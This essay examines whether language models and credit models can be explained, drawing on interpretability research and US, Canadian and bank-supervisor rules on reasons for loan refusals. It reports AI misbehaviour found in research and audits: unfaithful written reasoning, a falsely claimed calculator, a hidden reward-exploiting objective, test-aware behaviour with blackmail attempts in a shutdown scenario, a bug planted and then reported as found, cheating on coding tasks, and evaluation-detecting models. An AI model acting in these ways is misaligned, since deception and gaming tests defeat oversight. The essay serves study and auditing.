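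The model wrote this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Reasoning that a model writes beforehand is different, because the model reads its own text as it continues and may rely on it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of this kind, and only one was faithful:

- The model had to find the square root of 0.64 as a step in a longer problem. The graph showed that it got its answer from the square root of 64, as it wrote.
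- It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think it was guessing, though the graph may have missed something.
- It had the same cosine to find, but the user said that he had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that the model had divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine.

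To check the third result, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and each time the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new answer. In the square-root problem, by contrast, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

These examples show that written reasoning can be false in ways a reader would not notice, but three prompts chosen for the purpose can't establish how often this happens. The researchers call the prompts somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also had an important gap. Because attention was frozen, it did not show why the model used the suggested answer at all.

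The last test, in which the researchers changed the suggestion, doesn't require access to the weights. Suppose a loan officer adds the note "looks like a refusal to me" to an applicant's file, and the model writes three paragraphs about her unstable income before recommending refusal. A regulator can replace the note with "looks fine to me", or delete it, and run the file many times with each version. If the recommendation changes with the note but the paragraphs never mention it, the written reasons are not the whole explanation. However, the regulator would have to suspect the note first, whereas an attribution graph could occasionally reveal an influence they had not considered.

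## What developers' audits of their own models show

A regulator who doesn't know what to suspect can begin by asking whether the model has a tendency it shouldn't have, such as marking down applicants from certain postcodes across thousands of files, rather than why it refused one applicant. AI companies check their own models for unwanted tendencies before release, though they mostly look for deception and other unintended behaviour. They can sometimes determine whether a model has such a tendency without explaining any single output.

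### The planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether auditors could find an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Developers commonly train language models using a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on the claim that reward models have certain quirks, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these quirks and hide this from users.

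Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

The exercise doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. In a later online discussion, Marks said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, had proved a good alternative for this task. He took this to mean that training data are easier to make sense of without interpretability than he had realised. A right to inspect training data could therefore be as useful to a regulator as a right to inspect weights, at least when the data describe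 the problem openly. But a lending model would more likely pick up a bias against certain postcodes from thousands of past decisions that never mention the bias.

### The Jacobian lens

A year later, other researchers at Anthropic used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, to re-examine the model with the planted objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the tool, which turns the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

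To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change the stream at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Researchers read an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own last step, which gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

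The lens takes little compute because averaging lets it use the same matrix at each layer for every prompt, but averaging also removes information specific to the prompt. The lens only lists concepts available to the model at a given moment, whereas an attribution graph estimates what led to a particular token.

When the model with the planted objective began an answer, "reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the lens's top 25 words, even for the prompt "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The lens had detected a general property of the model, but that property does not explain the answer because it has nothing to do with the product of 17 and 23.

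This was an easier test than the one the four teams faced, because the researchers knew which words to count. Anthropic also published invited comments on the work from seven outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was very impressed by this result but warned that planting an objective can leave a model representing that narrow subject all the time. A tendency that arose in ordinary training might be much harder to see.

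Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When someone asked it for a routine function to check credit card numbers, the words the lens listed at the start of its answer included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The lens showed no sign of the problem on prompts that did not involve programming, so an auditor who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed it.

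### Audits of Claude

The same paper describes using the lens on Claude models that Anthropic has sold to the public. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It finds evidence that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so it appeared to behave well.

But the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71 percent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. To see whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words from the middle-layer activations. The model then mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7 percent). In most of the other runs it still declined on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely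 on signs that the scenario was artificial.

Nanda argues in his commentary that this experiment is confounded. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that has just written "this is a test" will continue differently from one that has not. The change in behaviour might therefore come from the missing sentence. He still expects a real effect that goes the same way. The researchers could separate the two explanations by blocking the words in the output while leaving the activations unchanged.

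Even with this doubt, the result matters for anyone who tests models from the outside. A regulator who submits invented loan files with different postcodes assumes the model will treat them like real ones. If the files look artificial, a model might handle them more carefully than it handles real applications.

In another audit, internal analysis changed how the researchers understood behaviour that looked like simple dishonesty. An automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out and instead reported invented progress in interpretability. At a position inside the search results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had identified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it retrieves,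 but they describe no intervention that tested this reading. Anthropic had already discussed the case in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. Nanda says he would not have thought of the prompt-injection explanation himself, and he counts the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

The researchers also used the lens on transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to find a bug in an operating system's core code. It failed, then inserted a bug to present as its discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the text turned towards this plan, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This supports the judgment that the false report was not an innocent mistake. But the auditors could already see the misconduct in the transcript, and the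 researchers again report no intervention. Nanda doesn't regard these cases as strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice, and suspects that using it to monitor for deception would produce many false alarms.

In the paper's best-controlled intervention, the researchers first trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions, asking it to summarize progress from transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug. On a scale from 0 (an open admission) to 1 (an outright lie), its average score was 0.07, down from 0.25 before training. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the trained model raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so it does not make every model less honest. On a second test of honesty, the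 removal reversed only part of the improvement.

Outsiders have checked the method more than the findings about Claude. Nanda and two junior researchers had an advance draft and built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reports that they replicated the core claims, although some effects were weak. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks could be because they made mistakes or because the model was less capable. They did not repeat the blackmail test or the other audits, which would require access to Claude's activations.

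### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

The evidence from Google DeepMind is less encouraging. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the company asked whether sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, would help detect harmful requests. These included requests with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's restrictions.

The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals. The researchers compared ordinary linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. They had expected the feature-based probes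 to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data.

The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single feature could not learn the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes also got worse when the researchers trained them on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

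The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers corrected this for all the detectors, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could uncover such flaws about as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more basic weakness. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though the designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

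Marks disputes what the DeepMind result shows. He expects that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so he thinks the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders find the right concepts. He also argues that using a probe only as a detector doesn't count as interpretability, because nobody has to understand what the probe responds to.

This second objection matters more for a disclosure rule. The best detector in the experiment reveals nothing about how the model works, so a company could build a very accurate one and still be unable to say why its model gave a particular answer. A probe also detects only what someone has named in advance, and it can pick up information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe could probably read an applicant's postcode from a lending model's activations just because the postcode is in the file.

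After these results, Smith and colleagues gave research on autoencoders a lower priority. Later in the year, the team stopped pursuing a complete account of how models work and turned to problems on which it could measure progress, such as finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model. Nanda (2025) explained this change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In a summary of the new strategy, Google DeepMind's researchers say that the earlier approach had made disappointing progress and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and models that act on their own. They now try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

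Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. But they also cite Anthropic's analysis of activations during a safety audit of Claude as a case in which interpretability work informed practical decisions.

### Nanda's argument and Anthropic's 2027 goal

Nanda now rejects an argument he once accepted, that interpretability would catch deception that other tests miss. Many researchers have hoped it would, because a deceptive model could write whatever its testers want to read but could not so easily disguise the computation behind the words. Nanda agrees that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence, but he thinks interpretability has equally deep problems, including overlapping concepts and the errors of its best tools. An auditor who finds no deception therefore can't tell whether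 the model is honest or the tools missed the deception.

Nanda wants companies to combine several imperfect methods, so that one may catch what another misses. He isn't calling for researchers to abandon the field, and he allows that AI systems doing research might make breakthroughs he can't foresee. Without one, he doubts that any method will be highly reliable against a system much more intelligent than its examiners. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

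Anthropic's target is more hopeful. Amodei wrote that the company aimed, by 2027, to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. The 2027 goal does not directly contradict Nanda's view, because the two seem to use different standards of reliability. Nanda suggests a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard of high reliability. A method that found four out of five problems would arguably meet Anthropic's goal, even if it missed the most skilful deception.

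As of mid-2026, Anthropic's own researchers did not claim to have reached the goal. Gurnee and colleagues write that they don't feel comfortable saying that the lens is sufficient for monitoring, or that every sophisticated plan would show up in it. Some computation evidently bypasses what the lens reads. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish text. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", but it kept writing in Spanish. A harmful habit that training had made equally automatic might not appear in the lens either. The lens also works less well for concepts that have no single-token name.

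To show that it had met the goal, Anthropic would need to run blind tests on many models with different known problems and report the false alarms as well as the detections. The exercise with four teams was a test of this kind, but it involved only one problem. The researchers have also given the lens to an automated auditor. On Nanda's reading, the lens helped somewhat more than sparse autoencoders in some settings, but it did much worse at spotting models that cheat on their tasks or switch languages unexpectedly. He is also unsure whether the answers used as the standard were correct.

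### What a regulator could infer from an audit

Suppose, using invented rates, that one in five lending models relies unlawfully on postcodes, and that an audit flags 60 percent of those models and 10 percent of the others. Among 100 models, the audit flags 12 of the 20 that violate the law and 8 of the 80 that don't, so a flag raises the probability of a violation from 20 to 60 percent. Of the 80 models the audit doesn't flag, 8 are in violation, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability only to 10 percent.

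Suppose the auditors follow up each alarm by removing the suspicious direction and checking whether the model's recommendations change. If this cuts the false alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent and keeps all the correct alarms, a confirmed alarm means an 88 percent probability of a violation. The probability of a violation after a clean audit only falls from 10 to about 9 percent, because the follow-up doesn't find violations that the audit missed. A regulator should therefore treat a word on a list as a lead and ask what happened when the company removed the corresponding direction. She should give a clean report little weight unless the company can show how often its method finds problems of that kind.

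Even a confirmed audit finding describes the model in general. If an audit established that postcodes influence many of the bank's recommendations, the woman whose loan it refused would still not know whether hers affected the decision. The company could remove the postcode direction while the model processes her file and see whether "decline" changes to "approve". If it does, the postcode made a difference in her case, though the rest of the computation remains unexplained. If the answer stays the same, her repayments may have been enough for a refusal on their own, or the model may have used her postcode by a route that the audit did not find.

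## What explanation duties in finance have achieved

If the bank in the loan example were American, the applicant would have a right to the reasons for her refusal, whatever kind of model the bank had used. Congress added this right to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, so American lenders have been explaining decisions that rest on a formula for about fifty years, though this duty has never required them to name a model's weights.

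### Specific principal reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the minimum score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may also name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted.

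With a traditional scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by subtraction. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for income and 20 for length of residence, while the average applicant gets 30 and 25. She is 18 points below average on income and 5 on residence, so income comes first. The commentary allows the lender to use the average for all applicants, the average for those who only just passed, or any method with substantially similar results. The two averages can produce different rankings, so the regulation relies on a convention and doesn't require anyone to establish a single true cause.

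More complex models don't give each factor its own points, but in May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, confirmed that companies using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons (CFPB, 2022). *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that this applies even if the model is so opaque that the lender can't identify the reasons. Lenders often use a second method to approximate what such a model does. A footnote in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

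A year later the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its own sample forms when none of those reasons accurately described the refusal. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The duty remains, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. But there is no longer an official statement that opacity does not excuse lenders, so an applicant making that argument would have to persuade a court from the text of the law.

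### One refusal explained by three methods

Lenders and researchers have several methods for explaining a complex model from its inputs and outputs. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, describes SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. It cites a 2024 British survey in which SHAP was one of the two methods financial firms used most.

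An invented credit formula is enough to show how the methods work and why they can disagree:

$$\text{score} = 100\,\frac{R}{I} + 10E$$

Here $R$ is the applicant's monthly debt repayments, $I$ is her monthly income, and $E$ is 1 if she is self-employed and 0 if she has an employer. The bank approves scores of up to 40. The applicant repays 720 euros a month, earns 1,900 and is self-employed, so her score is 37.9 + 10 = 47.9 and the bank refuses.

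SHAP divides the gap between her score and a reference score among the factors. Suppose the reference is a typical approved customer nationwide, who earns 3,000 euros, repays 600 and has an employer. His score is 20, which leaves a gap of 27.9. The analyst replaces the customer's values with the applicant's, one factor at a time. If he changes income before repayments, income adds 11.6 points, but if he changes it afterwards, it adds 13.9. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders:

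$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big]$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of factors, $\pi$ is an order, $B$ is the set of factors changed before factor $i$, and $v$ is the resulting score. Income gets 12.7 points, self-employment 10 and repayments 5.2. Real software usually averages over many reference customers. For a scorecard, where the points add up, this gives the same result as the subtraction in the commentary.

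LIME estimates how the model behaves for files similar to the applicant's. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the file, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results. Near this applicant, 100 euros more income lowers the score by about 2.0 points, and 100 euros less in repayments lowers it by about 5.3, so repayments look more important when changes are measured in euros. If the analyst measures changes in percent, the two factors look equally important, because a 10 percent change in either moves the score by 3.8 points.

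The counterfactual explanations for this refusal are that the bank would have approved the loan if she had earned 2,400 euros, repaid 570 or had an employer.

| Method | Income | Repayments | Self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a typical approved customer nationwide | 12.7 points | 5.2 points | 10 points |
| SHAP, compared with a typical approved customer in her region | 1.5 points | 16.4 points | 10 points |
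| LIME, for each 100 euros | 2.0 points | 5.3 points | Not in euros |
| Counterfactual | 500 euros more | 150 euros less | A job with an employer |

The regional customer in the second row earns 2,000 euros, repays 400 and has an employer. He also scores 20, so the gap is the same as before, but income moves from first to last in the list of reasons.

### Choosing among true explanations

Every figure in the table is correct, so the bank could send whichever explanation suited it. It could also remove self-employment from the list by using only self-employed reference customers, since the share for self-employment would then be zero. Similarly, if a model used postcodes and the bank compared each applicant only with approved customers from her own postcode, the postcode would never appear as a reason in the SHAP explanation.

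Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc methods such as SHAP can't supply the unique, truthful reasons that a legal duty seems to promise. A developer who uses SHAP to find faults in her own model wants the explanation to be right, but a lender that must give an explanation to an applicant who may sue has different interests. The lender also controls the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. The applicant sees only one result and can't tell what explanations other choices would have produced.

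Even analysts with no stake in the result have to choose between explanation methods. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had seen methods contradict one another and had no principled way to decide between them.

A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that produces misleading explanations under LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered files, which often combine details that no real applicant would have. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected such files and treated them differently. One decided real cases in a German credit dataset by gender but used a harmless factor for files that looked artificial. The explanations often attributed its decisions to the harmless factor. A language model that detects a test poses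 a similar problem, but these models were deliberately designed to do this.

In the loan example, a regulator with the formula could expose a selective explanation in minutes by recalculating the scores with other reference customers, and could also choose the reference group. The applicant has neither the formula nor the data on other customers, but she can test the counterfactual by applying again with proof of 2,400 euros. If nothing else has changed, the bank should approve her.

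### What bank supervisors expect

Banks must explain their models to supervisors as well as to applicants. Supervisors expect banks to understand the models they rely on, since a faulty one could cause large losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on these models from several countries and found that most of it doesn't mention explainability. The expectation is implicit in other requirements, such as that directors understand a model well enough to challenge it and that independent staff check whether its design is sound.

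Some writers distinguish explainability, which concerns why a model produced an output, from interpretability, which concerns how its inner workings produced it. SHAP and counterfactuals are methods of explainability, while a parameter-level explanation would fall under interpretability. These writers acknowledge that NIST, the American standards agency, defines the two words almost the other way round.

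They write that a strict requirement to explain how a model arrived at an outcome "may be challenging" for deep neural networks. But they also think it is impossible to attribute a deep network's output conclusively to combinations of its inputs, which suggests that no deep network could meet a strict enough requirement.

They list five limitations of the available techniques:

- An explanation may not match what the model actually did.
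- A small change in the input can lead to a very different explanation.
- An explanation that holds for one group of cases may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The fourth weakness makes the others harder to address, because a supervisor who can't measure correctness can't easily tell when an explanation is unfaithful or misleading. Insurance supervisors nevertheless suggested in 2025 that insurers might be allowed to use complex AI only together with tools such as LIME or Shapley values, whose limits they recognised. The circuits that researchers extract from language models have much the same weaknesses.

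Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that, under existing guidance, banks should examine risky models most closely, and that complexity is one of the things that make a model risky. A model that nobody can explain therefore gets a high risk rating, and the bank must meet the most demanding requirements, even those that depend on explaining it.

They propose accepting less explainability in some cases. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones. If the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly" better, and its explanations fell only a little short of the standard, the supervisor could allow it with safeguards. These might include frequent tests of whether the results are stable, closer human oversight, and automatic cut-offs that stop the model in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must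 hold, supervisors could limit the types of loan covered or set a stricter minimum for the result.

Accepting a less explainable model for its better predictions is reasonable when the concern is the bank's solvency, because better predictions reduce losses whether or not anyone understands them. It does less for an applicant whom the bank has refused. A model that predicts defaults better on average can still be wrong about her, and without an explanation she has less chance of showing it. In the United States, a supervisor's waiver would also not remove her statutory right to specific reasons. Nor may complex models always predict more accurately than interpretable ones, according to a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

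### New guidance in the United States and Canada

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replacing the main American guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one of several ways to check a model's design when examining the theory behind it is impractical. Supervisors can't criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

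The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies considered both too new and too fast-changing. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its older handbook on model risk (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook had required a judgment on whether hard-to-evaluate models were explainable enough for their use. An American bank that used a language model to assess loans in the summer of 2026 therefore had no specific federal guidance on how well it had to understand that model, though it still had to give applicants reasons.

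The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes how examiners may sort uses of AI into four risk tiers. One factor is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet legal obligations, such as notices to refused applicants. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, and AI-assisted underwriting, which is closer to the loan example, is in the second highest.

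The OCC's AI framework measures explainability by what the applicant is legally entitled to, so a bank could probably satisfy an examiner without mentioning any parameters. It also reduces the irony in the older guidance, because it says controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. But it creates no new requirements, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

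*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that American regulators have also asked banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents. A bank could answer with a log of what each agent read, did and had permission to do, which is much easier to produce than an explanation of the computation behind each step.

Canada, by contrast, covers AI in its general rules. Its supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published a draft of Guideline E-23 in November 2023. Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use* dates the final version to 11 September 2025. OSFI added more on explainability after the consultation because institutions had asked for it.

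Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, each institution sets its own explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Independent reviewers judge whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if those responsible for the model justify using it anyway. This is more lenient than the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, because the guideline doesn't require the model to outperform a simpler one.

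The strictest position in their review comes from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which requires a bank to treat a model it gets from another company as unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Applied literally, this would rule out every language model that a bank can rent.

### What readers do with explanations

An explanation duty is supposed to help people contest or correct decisions, and whether it does depends partly on who reads the explanation. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight experts about the explanation duties in the EU's AI Act. The experts said that a good explanation depends on the context and the audience. They found the law vague and wanted rules for particular fields, along with explanations designed around the people who use them. These interviews can show where professionals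 see difficulties, but not whether an explanation changes what applicants do after being refused.

Controlled experiments have tested whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw the inner workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing and correcting its large errors than people who saw only its output, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

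*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, reports a related problem. An AI system advised participants as they judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. Participants were more likely to accept the advice when the system explained it, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Both results weaken the case for a rule that relies on the loan officer to catch the model's errors, because a well-written explanation might make him less critical. They are weaker evidence about the applicant, because the participants had no special knowledge of the cases and little to gain from finding an error, whereas she knows what she earns and wants the loan. If she earns 2,400 euros and the notice gives her income as 1,900, she can see the mistake immediately, but she couldn't if the notice listed only "income".

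Specialists misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about tools that included SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that supervisors train their staff to understand what banks submit, which they call "no trivial task".

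### From scorecards to language models

Banks' practice of giving reasons in terms of the applicant's circumstances also works well when a language model makes the decision. An applicant who is told "repayments too high for income" can act on that reason just as they could if a scorecard had made the decision, and the bank can test the reason by running the model on altered files.

The methods for finding those reasons are harder to apply to a language model. The invented credit formula has three factors, so SHAP needs the score for only eight combinations. A loan file of 3,000 tokens, with each token as a factor, has about $10^{903}$ combinations. Software can sample a tiny fraction of them, but most would be files with random words missing, on which the model might behave oddly. The analyst could instead treat each fact in the file as one factor, but he would have to decide what counts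 as a fact, and someone else might divide the file differently.

A scorecard also gives the same score each time, while a language model's answer can vary between runs. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a supervisory check at one point in time may not be enough for systems whose output varies or whose behaviour changes after an update.

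Banks often build their own scorecards, but few can afford to build a large language model. In the 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this lack of knowledge may confine language models to low-risk work. American supervisors seem open to wider use. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as accepting that banks may consider generative AI for "material financial decisions", even though the OCC lists poor explainability among the challenges.

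A bank can avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract the applicant's income, repayments and type of employment from the file, then using a formula like the one above to make the decision. The bank would take the reasons for its decision from the formula. The applicant could check the extracted figures against her payslips and catch a misread number, which analysing the formula alone would not reveal. However, the decision would leave out anything useful the model might have found elsewhere in the file, such as a letter explaining a gap in her employment.

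## Which kinds of rule could be met and checked

If a bank lets a language model do no more than copy figures out of the loan file, and leaves the decision to a formula, it can give the applicant her reasons without naming a single weight. Opponents of a parameter-level mandate can point to arrangements like this and argue that nobody needs the mandate. Their full case has four premises:

1. A legal duty must state what counts as compliance.
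2. A regulator must be able to detect a false filing.
3. The filing must serve the purpose of the duty.
4. No less burdensome duty should serve that purpose as well.

The argument's conclusion is that legislatures should not require companies to explain outputs in terms of parameters, because such a duty would fail at least one of these tests. Each premise combines a principle about good law with a claim about the technology, and most of the disagreement is about the technology.

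### Saying what counts as compliance

In April 2025, Amodei wrote of interpretability checks that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He meant a general check-up of a model, which he compared to an MRI scan. His point applies at least as well to an explanation of a single loan refusal, since researchers disagree about whether the explanation should name parameters or features and how hard an examiner may try to show that it is wrong.

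Supporters can answer that vague standards are normal in law. Negligence law, for example, requires drivers to take reasonable care and leaves courts to decide what that means at a junction. Courts can do this by comparing a driver with other drivers, but engineers have no settled practice of explaining a model's outputs that a court could use for comparison.

A legislature could also set a standard by convention, as American credit rules do when they let a lender compare an applicant with either of two averages. A statute could name the software, the ablation, the metric and the circuit size, so that companies would know exactly what to file. The current lack of a standard therefore doesn't rule out a mandate by itself. But the filing would contain the result of that procedure, which may not be why the model refused a loan.

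This gap also appears elsewhere in AI policy. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises an OpenAI framework for setting out the pre-emption of other laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the framework depends on.

### Detecting a false filing

Regulators could audit a sample of explanations and fine companies that file false ones, as tax authorities do with returns, but a false explanation would be harder to prove. A tax inspector can compare declared income with bank statements. If a second analyst traces the loan refusal to different layers from those in the company's filing, the company may have lied, or the analyst may have chosen a different defensible ablation, and the company can always claim that the ablation explains the difference.

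A company can report experiments as well as interpretations. It might report that it removed a certain direction at layer 40 and the model then approved the loan in 91 runs out of 100. An examiner with access to the model can repeat the experiment, and if he gets only 12 approvals, the company will have to explain the difference. The examiner also needs to confirm that he is running the same model, so the company can record a cryptographic hash when the model makes the decision. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weights, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one of them.

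The need to detect false filings is therefore a strong objection to a rule that requires filing *the* explanation of an output, but a much weaker objection to one that requires filing experiments and their results.

### Serving a purpose

The applicant needs a reason she can act on, which a list of weights or features doesn't give her. Officials have other purposes, such as finding out whether a lender uses postcodes. They can test this by submitting altered files, but the test may fail if the model recognises it. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognising a test can change what a model does. In that case, an examiner who can inspect the model's internals might learn something that no outside test would show.

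Supporters also argue that the requirement would help indirectly, because a company that must explain its model's output will probably keep better records, hire people who study the model and hesitate before selling one that nobody understands. This is plausible, but other rules about a model's internals would have some of the same effect, and staff whose job is to get a filing accepted may not learn much about the model.

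### Less burdensome duties

In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lawfare, Amodei advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". By that standard, requiring a parameter-level account of an ordinary loan refusal looks excessive. Tracing a 1,000-token recommendation word by word would take an analyst at least 1,000 hours. By comparison, running 1,000 altered copies of the file through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or roughly 23 minutes on hardware that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

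The easier method only tests suspicions that someone already has, so it cannot fully replace tracing when nobody knows what to suspect.

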